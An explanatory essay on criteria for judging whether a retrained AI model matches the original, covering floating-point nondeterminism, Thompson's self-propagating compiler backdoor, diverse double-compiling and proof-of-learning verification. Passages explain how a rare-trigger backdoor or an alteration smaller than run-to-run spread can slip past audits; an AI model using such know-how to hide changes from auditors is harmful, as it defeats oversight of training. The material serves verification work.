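# When a Rebuilt AI Model Counts as the Same: Bitwise, Functional and Behavioral Equivalence

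## Rebuilding a trained model and the ways to call it the same

Rebuilding an AI model means training it again from its declared data, code and recipe, possibly with other software or on other chips. The rebuilt model rarely matches the original bit for bit, even when everyone follows the recipe, so anyone checking whether a rebuild succeeded first has to choose a criterion. Some engineers ask for identical files, others for nearly equal numbers, the same answers to the same questions, or only equal test scores. These criteria differ in how hard they are to meet and in how well they would reveal a deliberate or accidental change to the tools used for the rebuild.

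### Weights, steps and scores

A language model is a mathematical function that takes text and returns a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. Its weights are the numbers that determine this function. Open-1B, a small model that the company Gensyn built so that outsiders could check its training, has 1.61 billion weights and a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, as Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) report in *OPEN-1B*.

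Training starts with random weights and adjusts them in steps. In each step, the program feeds the model a batch of text, compares its predictions with the actual next tokens, and computes the loss, a number that grows as the model gives the right tokens less probability. The program then calculates the gradient, which shows how to change each weight to lower the loss, and a routine called the optimizer shifts the weights slightly in that direction. Open-1B's training took 80,957 steps and 400 billion tokens. A seed, here 42, starts the random number generator, so a second run with the same seed and generator draws the same initial weights and shuffles the documents in the same order. For every 100 steps, the team also published a checkpoint, a saved copy of the weights, often with the optimizer's state, from which training can resume.

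Engineers track training progress mainly through held-out loss and evaluation scores. Held-out loss is the average prediction error on text kept out of training; for Open-1B it fell from 6.59 to 2.58. Loss on the training text is noisier because some batches are harder than others. Evaluation scores come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks. Open-1B scored 48.6 percent on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the sensible continuation of a passage, and 25.9 percent on MMLU, a four-option multiple-choice exam on which blind guessing would score about 25 percent.

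The toolchain is everything that turns data and a recipe into a running model: the data pipeline, the training framework, the compilers, the numerical libraries, the drivers and the chips. Much of the arithmetic happens in kernels, small programs that each perform one numerical operation on a chip. Hatta (2026), in *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft*, lists seven ingredients that together determine how a trained model behaves: the training code, the dataset, the settings, the random numbers actually drawn, the software toolchain, the hardware and the resulting weights. Without all seven, someone cannot reconstruct the model or even check that the published weights came from the published procedure.

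Any layer of the toolchain can go wrong. *OpGuard* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) draws on large training runs at ByteDance and mentions chips that receive inconsistent copies of the weights, transfers that collide with computations, kernels that fail only in rare cases, and data loaders that deliver valid-looking batches in the wrong order. Such errors seldom stop the program. They often affect a single device or a few numbers at first and then spread. An error that changes the result without a crash or warning is called a silent fault.

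### Who needs a criterion

An auditor needs a standard of sameness to check a declared training recipe. A developer may publish a model's weights with the data and code it says produced them, but could also have slipped in undisclosed data, a bias or a backdoor, which is a hidden behavior that appears only on a particular trigger. To check, the auditor repeats all or part of the training and compares the resulting weights with the published ones. If honest repetition never yields the same weights, a mismatch doesn't show that the developer misreported the training, and the auditor needs a looser standard.

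A team that moves to new software or chips has the same problem, even when no one suspects bad faith. Meta trains recommendation models on both NVIDIA and AMD chips, and *Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (Zhang, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) describes how AI agents do part of the porting. The agents compile the code, read the error messages and apply fixes until the build succeeds. If a library has no AMD version, they can write a substitute. They also rewrite kernels for speed, and the workflow accepts a new kernel if its outputs match the old ones within a tolerance. One rewrite changed how a kernel accumulates its sums, so no one could expect its outputs to match the old ones bit for bit. Meta says whole models have "numerical parity" when the training losses on the two vendors' chips differ by no more than 0.3 percent and a measure of prediction quality differs by about one part in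 ten thousand.

People who recreate a lost toolchain have no working original to run beside the new one, so published figures may be all they can aim at. In a note quoted by Willison (2026), the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy describes aiming at a figure. OpenAI trained GPT-2 in 2019 on 32 of Google's TPU chips for a week. Karpathy's new code surpassed GPT-2's level in about three hours on eight NVIDIA chips, as measured by a combined score over 22 evaluations on which GPT-2 reaches 0.256525. Matching a score in this way is a fair way to compare capability and cost, but it would be poor evidence that the two models are the same, and Karpathy does not use it for that.

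Formal standards also leave the criterion open. The Open Source Initiative's Open Source AI Definition requires enough information about the data for a skilled person to build a "substantially equivalent system", but does not specify how to measure equivalence. Hatta proposes requiring developers who cannot reproduce a model bit for bit to declare in advance a numerical tolerance and the statistical test for whether a rebuilt model meets it.

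### Why the bits differ

Computers store most weights and intermediate results in floating point, a format that keeps a fixed number of significant digits and rounds off the rest. The 32-bit version keeps 24 binary digits. Around 100,000,000, neighboring 32-bit numbers lie 8 apart, so 100,000,001 does not exist in the format and the chip rounds it back to 100,000,000. Hence:

(100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 = 0

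(100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 = 1

In exact arithmetic, both lines equal 1. In the first line, rounding removes the 1 before the subtraction takes place. Swapping the two terms of a single addition doesn't change the result, but changing which additions come first can, because each one is rounded before the next begins. This means that floating-point addition is not associative. *RepDL* (Xie, Zhang and Chen, 2025) demonstrates the same effect with 0.5 and one billion.

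This is a routine problem on AI chips because they add thousands of numbers at once. They split a long sum into parts, add each part separately and combine the results. Take the four numbers 100,000,000, 1, −100,000,000 and 1, whose true sum is 2. One processor adding them from left to right gets 1. Two processors that take one half each get 100,000,000 and −100,000,000, which add up to 0. If they take alternate numbers instead, they get 0 and 2, and the total happens to be correct.

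In a real model the terms are less lopsided and the discrepancies much smaller. In *UE5M3 FP4 Block Scaling for Stable Language Model Pretraining* (2026), for example, the chip's native low-precision multiplication returned 0.1630859375 and a software method returned 0.162109375 from the same inputs. These are adjacent values in the output's 16-bit format. Even a difference this small enters the next weight update, and it can grow over many steps.

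Several things determine the order of addition, and few of them appear in a recipe. *CertiSum* (Rhyner, Gao and colleagues, 2026) points to how engineers divide a model and its data among chips, and to the communication library, which chooses a pattern for combining partial sums based on the size of the message and the shape of the network. Some frameworks time several kernels at the start of a run and keep the fastest, which can differ from one run to the next. Some kernels let each thread add its share to a running total as soon as it finishes, so the order of addition depends on the order in which the threads finish.

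### Repeating a run on the same machine and on another

Determinism means that the same program on the same machine gives the same bits every time. Cross-hardware reproducibility is the stronger property that the same computation gives the same bits on different kinds of chip. Donaghy and colleagues warn that people often confuse the two, and that a run can repeat perfectly on its own chip but give different bits from an identical run on another kind of chip.

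Most frameworks offer a deterministic mode, which is usually slower. PyTorch's official notes, *Reproducibility* (2026), explain how to turn it on but don't guarantee identical results across releases, individual code changes or platforms. Even with identical seeds, a run on an ordinary processor may give different results from one on a graphics chip (GPU).

In an experiment by Rhyner and colleagues, a model's computation was deterministic, but its result depended on how many GPUs shared the work. When they spread an eight-billion-weight model over four GPUs instead of two and changed nothing else, some of its top choices for the next token changed, even before training began. With a 4-bit number format, 18 times as many choices changed as with a common 16-bit one. Yet each two-GPU run produced the same bits when the researchers repeated it.

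Chips from different vendors can produce different results even when they add numbers in the same order. Some compute a × b + c in one instruction and round once, while others use two instructions and round twice. Apple's GPUs replace numbers extremely close to zero with zero, while NVIDIA's keep them by default. The same seed produces different random numbers on different platforms, and mathematical libraries return logarithms that differ in the last digits. Engineers can remove all these differences, but this slows training. Rhyner and colleagues trained a model for 200 steps on AMD and on NVIDIA chips and obtained identical bits throughout, using a method that computes most sums without intermediate rounding error. In their timings on AMD chips, the method lengthened each training step by 12 to 60 percent for larger inputs.

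Rounding differences can be useful evidence. In *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, Cankaya (2026) reproduced language model outputs to the last bit by imitating several NVIDIA chips in software. Cankaya argues that the accumulated rounding errors form a signature of the setup that produced them.

### The criteria, from strictest to loosest

Two models are bitwise equivalent when every stored number is identical to the last bit. This can be checked with a hash function, which condenses a file of any size into a short string. For practical purposes, two files with the same hash are identical. The criterion needs no threshold, so there is no dispute about whether the weights match. It does not cover the software that later runs them, and identical weights can still produce different predictions, as they did on four GPUs.

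Numerical closeness holds when the numbers differ by less than a chosen tolerance. That tolerance is hard to choose. Zhou and colleagues observe that a difference of 0.0001 may be acceptable in the raw scores a model assigns to tokens but may indicate a serious bug in a loss or a normalizing constant. A generous tolerance also hides small systematic errors, such as a few missing rows in a gradient.

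Two models are behaviorally equivalent when they give the same outputs, or the same distribution of outputs, for every input. Models with nearly identical weights may not meet this standard. Suppose a model scores two candidate words at 7.3126 and 7.3125 and always outputs the one with the higher score. A rebuild whose weights differ only in the fifth decimal place may reverse the order of the two words, output the other one and then continue with a different sentence.

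The reverse can happen too, so the order of the criteria is only rough. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025), a survey, describes what happens when someone swaps two hidden units, the internal nodes of a network, together with their connections. The weights change places in the file, so a number-by-number comparison shows large differences, but the function is the same apart from rounding. A layer with only ten hidden units allows more than 3.5 million such arrangements.

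Functional equivalence, which Zhou and colleagues call "behavior alignment", is the loosest criterion. It holds when two models do the same job equally well, with loss curves or evaluation scores that match within a margin. Meta's 0.3 percent standard is an example. Two models that each answer 90 of 100 questions correctly are functionally equivalent even if they miss entirely different questions and so disagree on 20 of them.

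Mathematicians and security researchers use "functionally equivalent" in a much stricter sense. *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (2019), a study of how attackers copy a model by querying it, reserves the term for a copy that gives the same output as the original on every possible input. It uses "fidelity" for agreement on inputs from a chosen distribution, which roughly matches behavioral equivalence here, and "task accuracy" for doing the job well, which roughly matches functional equivalence. Fidelity and task accuracy can differ considerably. *Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction* (2024) cites a case in which an attacker with the complete training data and settings still reached at most 93.4 percent fidelity.

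No finite test establishes the strict version. For a model with Open-1B's vocabulary that reads passages of 4,096 tokens, the number of possible inputs has more than 20,000 digits, so any list of test questions covers a tiny fraction of them. Proving equivalence from the weights is also hard. *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* (2025) proves that, for a simple and common type of network with two or more hidden layers, deciding whether two networks compute the same function is coNP-complete. A single input on which they differ proves that they are not equivalent. But unless P equals NP, which most computer scientists doubt, no method can show in manageable (polynomial) time, for all such networks, that no such input exists. Every practical test of behavior is therefore a sample, and its value depends on which inputs the tester picked.

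### Two questions for every criterion

**Does the alteration move the measure by more than the run-to-run spread?** The run-to-run spread is how much rebuilds with an unaltered toolchain differ from one another on a given measure. Suppose ten such rebuilds score between 48.1 and 49.0 on a benchmark. An altered toolchain that produces a model scoring 48.7 would go unnoticed, but one that lowers the score by three points would not. With bitwise equivalence and a fully reproducible toolchain, the spread is zero, so changing even a single stored bit is detectable. If the toolchain is not reproducible, unaltered rebuilds also fail the bitwise test, so failing it is not evidence of an alteration. A backdoor can also go undetected when the measure is an average. Donaghy and colleagues note that a few data points are enough to plant one, and a behavior that appears only on a rare trigger hardly changes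 a loss computed over ordinary text.

A comparison cannot detect an error or alteration that both sides share, however strict the criterion. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a training run in which many groups of chips hold copies of the same weights, and engineers regularly hash the copies to confirm that they are still identical. The checks exposed defective chips and several subtle programming errors, but a kernel that computes the same wrong value on every chip would leave all the hashes equal. *TTrace* (2025) presents a tool that compares a run on many devices with a single-device reference that the developers trust. The tool reveals mistakes in how the program divides the work, but it would not detect a fault in a library that both versions use.

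Using different chips, libraries and programmers would remedy this by making the two sides more independent, but it would also bring back legitimate rounding differences. These widen the spread between results, and alterations smaller than the spread can go undetected. Compilers, which translate source code into programs, avoid this trade-off. Their output contains no accumulated rounding noise, so engineers can rebuild a compiler by two separate routes and still require identical bits.

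## Compilers: how bit-for-bit rebuilds expose an altered tool

A compiler turns source code into an executable, a file of instructions that a computer runs. The compiler is an executable too, and its developers usually produce each new version by compiling its source code with an older version or an existing copy of the same version. Programmers can read the source code, but executables are so long and hard to follow that hardly anyone reads them.

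In his 1984 Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Unix co-creator Ken Thompson described a C compiler he had altered to add a backdoor whenever it compiled the login program. When the altered compiler compiled a new compiler, it passed the alteration on, even though the source code of both the compiler and the login program was clean. Paul Karger and Roger Schell had described this kind of attack in 1974, in a security evaluation of the Multics operating system.

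An auditor who read every line of that source code would have found nothing. Ordinary testing would probably have missed the alteration too, because such a compiler handles other programs correctly. Wheeler (2009), in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, mentions a real case in which a virus modified installations of the Delphi compiler so that they infected every program they compiled.

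### Rebuilding with the same compiler

People usually check an executable against its source by compiling the source again. Reproducible Builds' *Definitions* calls a build reproducible if anyone who starts from the same source code, instructions and build environment gets "bit-by-bit identical copies of all specified artifacts". The artifacts are the main products, such as executables, and people normally compare them by hash. Notes from the project's *Collaborative Working Sessions* propose treating a build as a mathematical function whose output depends only on its declared inputs.

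The project's early notes, *Defining Reproducible Builds I*, also rule out specialized comparison programs. If a build writes the current time into a file, its developers have to remove that timestamp as part of the build. This strictness saves work later. GNU's *Reproducible Builds*, a chapter of the Mes compiler manual, notes that finding out whether two builds differ only in a timestamp or a directory name can take a nontrivial investigation.

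In *David A. Wheeler's Page on Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, Wheeler recommends a looser check for software whose developers don't go to this trouble. It tests whether a package is at least "semantically equivalent" to a rebuild, meaning that the two differ only in things like dates and a short list of harmless extra files. He considers this a weaker claim than identity. The check also needs a more complex tool and an assumption that the original program doesn't act on the parts the tool ignores.

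Reproducible builds are good at exposing tampering on one company's build server. Several parties can rebuild the program on their own machines and, as OpenSSF's *Reproducible Build* recommends, treat any result that differs as suspect. But the compiler is part of the build environment. If all the parties use the same altered compiler, it alters all their executables in the same way, and the hashes still match.

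Rebuilding the compiler with itself doesn't help either. Many developers, including those of the widely used compiler GCC, routinely compile the compiler, use the result to compile it again, and check that the output has stopped changing. This test finds many accidental errors, but an altered compiler that reproduces itself exactly will pass. Thompson's own version did not pass at first because, as Wheeler reports, a bug made it grow by one byte at every recompilation. Colleagues noticed the growth, but Thompson was unsure whether they ever understood the cause. The version of the code that is now public lacks that bug.

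### Two routes to the same executable

In a short online post in 1998, Henry Spencer suggested using a second, unrelated compiler to detect an altered one. Wheeler named the method diverse double-compiling, worked out when it succeeds, and tried it on real compilers.

Call the suspect compiler A, its source code s, and the unrelated compiler T. Write c(s, X) for the executable that results from compiling s with compiler X. In the simplest case, A's developers say that they compiled A with itself, so A should equal c(s, A). The tester then compiles the same source twice:

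stage 1 = c(s, T)

stage 2 = c(s, stage 1)

Stage 1 will almost certainly have different bits from A, because T and A translate the same source into different instructions and may produce code for different kinds of processor. But if T is a correct compiler and A is unaltered, stage 1 and A are both working versions of the program that s describes, so they must produce the same output from the same input. The tester then compiles s with stage 1, and the output, stage 2, should be bit-for-bit identical to A.

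Suppose, for example, that T generates slow code and A generates fast code. Stage 1 runs slowly because T compiled it, but it generates fast code because it follows A's source. Stage 2, which Stage 1 compiles, is therefore a fast program that generates fast code, just like A, and it keeps nothing of T's style of translation.

If A contains a hidden alteration, stage 2 won't match A. The alteration isn't in s, and T presumably doesn't add it, so neither stage 1 nor stage 2 contains it.

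| Comparison | A is unaltered | A has a self-copying alteration |
|---|---|---|
| A and A's source compiled with A | identical | identical |
| A and stage 1 | different | different |
| A and stage 2 | identical | different |

Some developers build A with a different compiler, called the parent compiler, which is often an older version of A. In that case, the tester uses T to compile the parent compiler's source, then uses the result to compile s.

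### The assumptions behind the test

Wheeler used an automated theorem prover to show that if stage 2 equals A, then A does exactly what its source code specifies. He also used it to prove that stage 2 will equal A if no one has tampered with anything. Both results depend on assumptions that a tester has to check.

The program that s describes must compile s deterministically. This is seldom a serious obstacle, because compiler developers want repeatable output for their own testing. T doesn't need to be deterministic, fast or complete. It may even have bugs or malicious alterations, as long as none of them affects how it compiles s.

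The source must also stay within what the programming language guarantees. Wheeler's example is a C program that reads a number, adds one and prints the result. Given 5, it must print 6 whichever correct compiler produced it, but its output for 2,147,483,648 may depend on the compiler, because the C standard doesn't require ordinary integers to hold numbers that large. If compiler A relied on such a case while compiling itself, stage 2 could differ from A without any fault in T.

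The tester also needs the right source code, including any build settings that affect the result. The method does not detect a bug or backdoor written openly into s, because the flaw will be in both A and stage 2, which will still match. In 2016, users discovered that a version of Microsoft's Visual Studio was inserting usage-reporting calls into the programs it compiled. Wheeler notes that his method wouldn't typically detect such additions. A match does make reading the source worthwhile, because the reader then knows that the executable contains nothing else.

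Finally, T must not carry the same alteration as A. If it did, T would put the alteration into stage 1, stage 1 would put it into stage 2, and the comparison would succeed. Using an unrelated compiler as T makes this shared fault less likely but doesn't rule it out. The tester still has an advantage, because an attacker would have to alter every compiler that someone might later use as T. The tester can choose T after the attack, repeat the test with several compilers, write a private one, or use one older than A.

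In a 1980s experiment that raises a doubt about this reasoning, John Knight and Nancy Leveson found that programs written separately to the same specification failed on the same inputs more often than independence would predict. Wheeler accepts that his test would miss an accidental mistake that both compilers shared. He argues that this matters little for deliberate alterations, since no one writes a self-copying alteration by accident, let alone the same one twice. That seems right for the attack he has in mind, but the test is much less reassuring about ordinary bugs, because two teams can easily introduce the same bug by misreading the same difficult passage of a specification.

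### What happened with real compilers

Wheeler first tested the Tiny C Compiler, with GCC as T. Stage 2 did not match, for two reasons. When the compiler had compiled itself, a bug made it choose longer but equivalent forms of some instructions. It also stored certain 10-byte numbers in 12 bytes and never set the last two, so their contents depended on the environment. Neither difference affected how compiled programs normally ran. After Wheeler fixed both problems, the hashes were identical. However, he had also used GCC to build the first compiler in the Tiny C chain, so the trial showed that two build routes can produce identical output but was poor evidence against an alteration in GCC.

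The clearest test of detection used two small Lisp compilers by Wolfgang Goerigk, one correct and one deliberately altered. Both generated the same code for a program that computes factorials, and both could regenerate themselves from the correct source, so neither check revealed the alteration. Wheeler's stage 2 was identical to the correct compiler but differed from the altered one. The differences included instructions that referred to a login program, which no compiler should single out.

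Wheeler then tested the method at industrial scale on GCC. He first hoped to check the copy distributed with the Fedora operating system, but Fedora had not recorded enough information to recreate it. Instead, he built a new copy of GCC 3.0.4 and used Intel's compiler as T. Again the bits differed at first. After a long search, he found that GCC's build scripts had copied one library from the previous stage instead of recompiling it, so the finished program mixed the output of two compilers. Once he corrected this, all the files matched. The result shows that the method works on a large compiler, but it doesn't show that the copies of GCC people were using were unaltered.

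Others later applied the method to the compiler in GNU Mes, a project that aims to rebuild a whole operating system from a very small trusted starting point. They got bit-for-bit identical results on three Linux distributions with three major versions of GCC, and later with the Tiny C Compiler. Wheeler welcomes this but says it adds only limited confidence, because the three GCC versions are closely related and the distributions share many components.

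In the Tiny C and GCC trials, the mismatches came from harmless accidents. A mismatch proves that at least one assumption is false, without showing which one. Requiring a bit-for-bit match catches very small alterations, but someone has to explain every differing byte before trusting the result.

### From compilers to training

Bitwise equivalence is easy to check, but in these examples it reveals an altered compiler only when the two executables come from independent tools. Those tools, A and stage 1, must be functionally equivalent in the strict sense that they give identical outputs, at least when they compile s. Wheeler never tests this equivalence directly, and no general procedure could decide it for arbitrary programs. He infers it from the correctness of T, then compares the executables the two tools produce, which requires only a hash.

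Hatta compares an AI training pipeline to a compiler, with the data and recipe as the source and the weights as the product. No one can audit a very large model by reading its weights, so an auditor has to check how the developer produced them. An exact replay, which Open-1B allows, can confirm the developer's account. Exposing faults in the toolchain itself requires an independent check, such as training on a second stack, as engineers at Amazon did.

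A language standard determines what a valid program must do, so two correct compilers have to produce programs that behave the same. The comparison with model training fails here because an ordinary training recipe doesn't fix the order of addition, so two correct numerical libraries can return slightly different sums. In the terms of the Reproducible Builds discussions, that order is an undeclared input that affects the output. If an unrelated toolchain produces different weights, rounding may therefore be the only cause.

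Compiling also removes the second tool's peculiarities, because T's style of translation affects stage 1, which the tester discards after using it. In training, the second toolchain's rounding stays in the weights. A mismatch between weights is also harder to interpret. Wheeler could list the extra instructions in the Lisp compiler and see what they were for, but an auditor comparing two sets of weights has billions of slightly different numbers.

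A recipe could restore the missing guarantee by specifying how to round every sum. Rhyner and colleagues showed that this is possible, though slower, by getting identical results on AMD and NVIDIA chips. However, both chips ran the same team's method, so a mistake in that method could have affected both results.

Auditors can also apply diverse double-compiling to the toolchain without training anything. Training frameworks and drivers are ordinary software, and Wheeler explains that a tester can widen the "compiler" under test to include every program on a machine, provided the source code is available. A match would show that these programs contain nothing beyond their source. It would not reveal a kernel whose source has the wrong formula, since both builds would contain the same mistake. It would not verify the chips either. Wheeler thinks the method could in principle extend to hardware,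 but physical chips have small defects, and there is no simple way to establish that two chips are equal.

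## One changed bit: why weights drift apart in honest reruns

Training usually enlarges the rounding differences between two toolchains, and runs that start one bit apart can end with very different weights. An auditor who rebuilds a model should therefore expect the new weights to differ greatly from the published ones, even if the recipe is honest and the tools are sound. Checking how close the weights are is more useful when the auditor repeats only a short stretch of training, before the differences grow much.

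### The smallest possible change to one weight

The finding goes back to Summers and Dinneen's *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization* (2021). They studied how much each source of randomness in training contributes to the differences between runs. Their main test case was a 14-layer image classifier for CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes. The classifier reached about 90 percent accuracy after 500 epochs, or passes through the training pictures.

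Three of the sources had seeds: the initial weights, the order of the pictures, and the random cropping and flipping that adds variety to them. The fourth was cuDNN, an NVIDIA library whose fast kernels can give slightly different results each time. It has no seed, but the researchers could switch it to a deterministic mode that was about 15 percent slower. For each source, they trained 100 models, varying that source and holding the others fixed, and they did the same for several combinations.

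All four sources had nearly the same effect, although most people had assumed that the initial weights mattered most. The researchers then looked for the smallest change that would still produce this effect. They changed only one weight, chosen at random from the first layer, and moved it to the next number that the 32-bit format can hold, for example from −0.0066514308 to −0.0066514313.

| What differed between the 100 runs | Standard deviation of accuracy (percentage points) | Standard deviation of cross-entropy |
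|---|---|---|
| Initial weights | 0.23 | 0.0074 |
| Order of the pictures | 0.25 | 0.0082 |
| Cropping and flipping | 0.23 | 0.0072 |
| cuDNN kernels | 0.22 | 0.0083 |
| All four | 0.26 | 0.0072 |
| One bit of one initial weight | 0.21 | 0.0068 |

In one pair of training runs that differed by a single bit at the start, the accuracies were 25.74 and 25.56 percent after the first epoch, and 41.27 and 30.85 percent after the third. By the end, the accuracies were close again, at 90.12 and 90.0 percent, although models from such runs disagreed on about a tenth of the test images.

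Summers and Dinneen expressed this sensitivity as a condition number, the change in a result divided by the change in the input. Changing one weight by roughly 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ moved the final cross-entropy by about 0.009, which gives a condition number of 1.8 × 10⁷. The condition number for accuracy, measured in percentage points, is 2.6 × 10⁸. These figures describe one pair of runs and are not a fixed rate of growth. Replacing all the initial weights led to about the same final variation, so the condition number for that much larger change would be far smaller.

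The one-bit result explains why the rows of the table look so alike. Anything that alters any weight causes at least as much variation as the one-bit change. In a rebuild, a new library version or a different order of addition can therefore cause as much variation as a new seed.

Linear models, which have no hidden layer, were an exception. Their loss is bowl-shaped, with a single lowest point, and 100 runs with one-bit changes gave the same answer for every test picture. Adding one hidden layer brought the variation back. It also appeared in a small language model and a larger image classifier, while a network for recognizing handwritten digits was less sensitive. Using other optimizers, changing the learning rate (the setting for how far each step moves the weights) and limiting the size of the gradients did not reduce the variation. Averaging the predictions of several checkpoints and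 of several cropped versions of each picture reduced the variation in the answers by up to 61 percent, but this does not bring the weights any closer together.

Changing chips has a similar effect. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, trained the same models on three types of NVIDIA GPU with the same software, seed and deterministic settings. Reruns on the same type of GPU matched exactly, but the weights from different types moved further apart as training went on. Calculating in 64-bit precision and rounding the results to 32 bits did not stop the drift. In an image classifier, only about 25 numbers per training step rounded differently on two GPUs, and that was enough to separate the runs. Changing the order of the data drove the weights further apart than changing the GPU did, so the near-equality that Summers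 and Dinneen found does not hold for every model and measure.

### Copying a network and disturbing one copy

Summers and Dinneen made their one-bit change before the first training step. To find out how the timing matters, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, used a copy-and-perturb procedure:

1. Choose a network with random or already trained weights.
2. Train it for a chosen number of steps.
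3. Copy it and add a small disturbance to the weights of one copy.
4. Train both copies to the end with the same batches, the same random numbers and deterministic kernels.
5. Measure how far apart they have ended up.

Without a disturbance, the two copies came out identical, so any final difference must come from step 3. The disturbance was either random noise or the effect of one extra batch of training data. The researchers scaled it to a chosen percentage of the size of the network's initial weights.

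They used four measures of divergence. The simplest is weight distance, the ordinary straight-line distance extended to as many dimensions as there are weights. For two networks with weights θ and θ′, it is:

distance = √[(θ₁ − θ′₁)² + (θ₂ − θ′₂)² + … + (θₙ − θ′ₙ)²]

The relative distance is the gap divided by the length of θ, which is θ's distance from a network with all weights at zero. A value of 0.4 means the gap is 40 percent of that length.

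The loss barrier measures whether mixtures of the two networks still work. A mixture takes a share α of each weight from one network and the rest from the other. If L is the training loss, then:

barrier = the largest value, for α between 0 and 1, of L(αθ + (1 − α)θ′) − [αL(θ) + (1 − α)L(θ′)]

Kwok and colleagues calculated this at 11 evenly spaced values of α. If both networks have a loss of 0.1 and the halfway mixture has a loss of 1.3, the barrier is at least 1.2. Researchers picture the loss as a landscape with the weights as coordinates, and a barrier as a ridge between two valleys, or basins. When the barrier is close to zero, they treat the two networks as lying in the same basin.

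### Reordered neurons

Both measures can mislead when two networks hold the same neurons (hidden units) in a different order. Take a network with one input x and two neurons. The first neuron multiplies x by 2, the second multiplies it by −4, and each replaces a negative result with zero. The output is 3 times the first result plus 5 times the second:

f(x) = 3 × max(0, 2x) + 5 × max(0, −4x)

For x = 1 the output is 6, and for x = −1 it is 20. Now swap the two neurons along with their connections:

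g(x) = 5 × max(0, −4x) + 3 × max(0, 2x)

The sum is the same for every x, but the file that stored the weights as (2, −4, 3, 5) now stores them as (−4, 2, 5, 3), so every position holds a different value. The weight distance from the original network to its reordered copy is √80, or about 8.9, while the distance to a network with all its weights at zero is only about 7.3.

The barrier is misleading here too, because the halfway mixture is a poor network even though the two original networks compute the same function. The mixture has the weights (−1, −1, 4, 4) and gives 0 for x = 1 and 8 for x = −1, while both originals give 6 and 20.

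For this reason, Kwok and colleagues also measured the barrier again after a matching algorithm had lined up the neurons as closely as it could. Their fourth measure compares the networks' representations rather than their weights. They fed the same examples to both networks and compared which ones each network represented as similar in one of its last layers. The result is an angle, which is zero when the two patterns of similarity match.

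### The early unstable phase

In a 20-layer image classifier, disturbing the initial weights by 0.01 percent reliably led to a large barrier at the end of training. Changing a single weight by an amount well below normal hardware noise was enough. The same disturbances had much less effect when applied after only 0.5 percent of training, or about 125 steps. Halfway through, a disturbance had to be about 10 percent to leave any barrier.

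Lining up the two copies' neurons did not lower these barriers. The matching algorithm may have missed a better arrangement, but the internal representations also differed, so the copies had probably learned different functions. Networks were more stable when they were shallower and wider, or when their learning rate rose more slowly at the start. Even combining these changes did not eliminate the barriers caused by disturbing the initial weights.

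A tiny disturbance can send a network to another basin only in the early phase of training, but later disturbances can still change the weights and some of the answers. Summers and Dinneen trained models identically for the first 50 of 500 epochs before introducing randomness, and the final accuracies varied almost as much as with randomness from the start. This does not necessarily contradict a short sensitive phase, because their randomness continued for the rest of the run, while Kwok and colleagues made one disturbance and then kept everything equal. Summers and Dinneen also measured scores rather than barriers, and networks in the same basin can still perform differently on individual examples.

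Language models can also be sensitive to small changes well after training starts. In *Hidden Sensitivity in LLM Pre-training*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 77 million weights for 5,000 steps and disturbed it at different checkpoints by a nominal 0.00001. The relative weight distance reached about 0.4 in the 1,000 steps after a disturbance at step 2,000, but stayed below 0.015 after one at step 4,000. The held-out loss differed by at most 0.06 in either case, so the loss curve barely showed the difference. With two other seeds, the most sensitive checkpoints were at steps 1,500 and 3,500.

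Much of this pattern may reflect the learning rate. Across ten checkpoints, the learning rate correlated at 0.98 with how far apart the two copies' updates ended up, more closely than the researchers' own sensitivity score did. Disturbing the optimizer's running averages of past gradients had about as much effect as disturbing the weights, so resuming a run faithfully requires the optimizer's state as well as the weights.

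### Pre-trained models and the exceptions

Kwok and colleagues found that networks were usually far more stable during fine-tuning, when a network that has already learned one task learns another. In one experiment, they trained a 50-layer image classifier on pictures in 100 classes and then fine-tuned it on CIFAR-10. When fine-tuning started from a late checkpoint, disturbances of up to 1 percent left barriers that rounded to zero.

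The weight distances were still large. A disturbance of 0.001 percent at the start of fine-tuning led to a distance of 39.4, and a disturbance a thousand times larger led to 40.4. An auditor who saw only the two distances couldn't tell which disturbance was larger, or that the networks had ended in the same basin.

More pre-training did not always make a network more stable. Kwok and colleagues fine-tuned the language model MultiBERT from published checkpoints at 20,000, 200,000 and 2 million steps of pre-training. On two of the five language tasks, the last checkpoint led to the largest barriers. Later checkpoints of OLMo, a language model with about a billion weights, were also less stable in some cases when fine-tuned on math problems. Among four image models, the one with an extra round of training had barriers about ten times as large as those of its closest counterpart. The researchers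 suspect that long training fits some models too closely to their original data, but they did not test this.

Larger weight distances came with larger barriers in the image classifiers trained from scratch, but there was little or no such link in the fine-tuned language models. Weight distance also did not grow exponentially, contrary to what a simple model of chaos would predict, so an auditor can't use a standard growth curve to work out how much distance an honest rerun should produce.

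### Proof-of-learning and short segments

An auditor can avoid most of this growth by restarting from a saved checkpoint and repeating only a few steps. In *Proof-of-Learning*, Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021) built an early verification scheme on this idea. It was meant to help developers prove they had trained a disputed model, and to let people who outsource training check the work.

During training, the developer saves checkpoints of the weights at regular intervals and logs which examples went into each batch, a hash of those examples, and settings such as the learning rate. The verifier first checks that the initial weights fit the random distribution the developer declared, or that they come with their own proof. The verifier then selects the segments of each epoch in which the weights moved furthest, because errors in a false record should be easiest to see there. For each segment,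 the verifier loads the starting checkpoint, repeats the steps with the logged batches, and measures the distance between the resulting weights and the next saved checkpoint.

The scheme accepts a segment if this distance is no more than a tolerance δ, which has to lie between two other distances:

largest error in an honest rerun < δ < distance between two independently trained models

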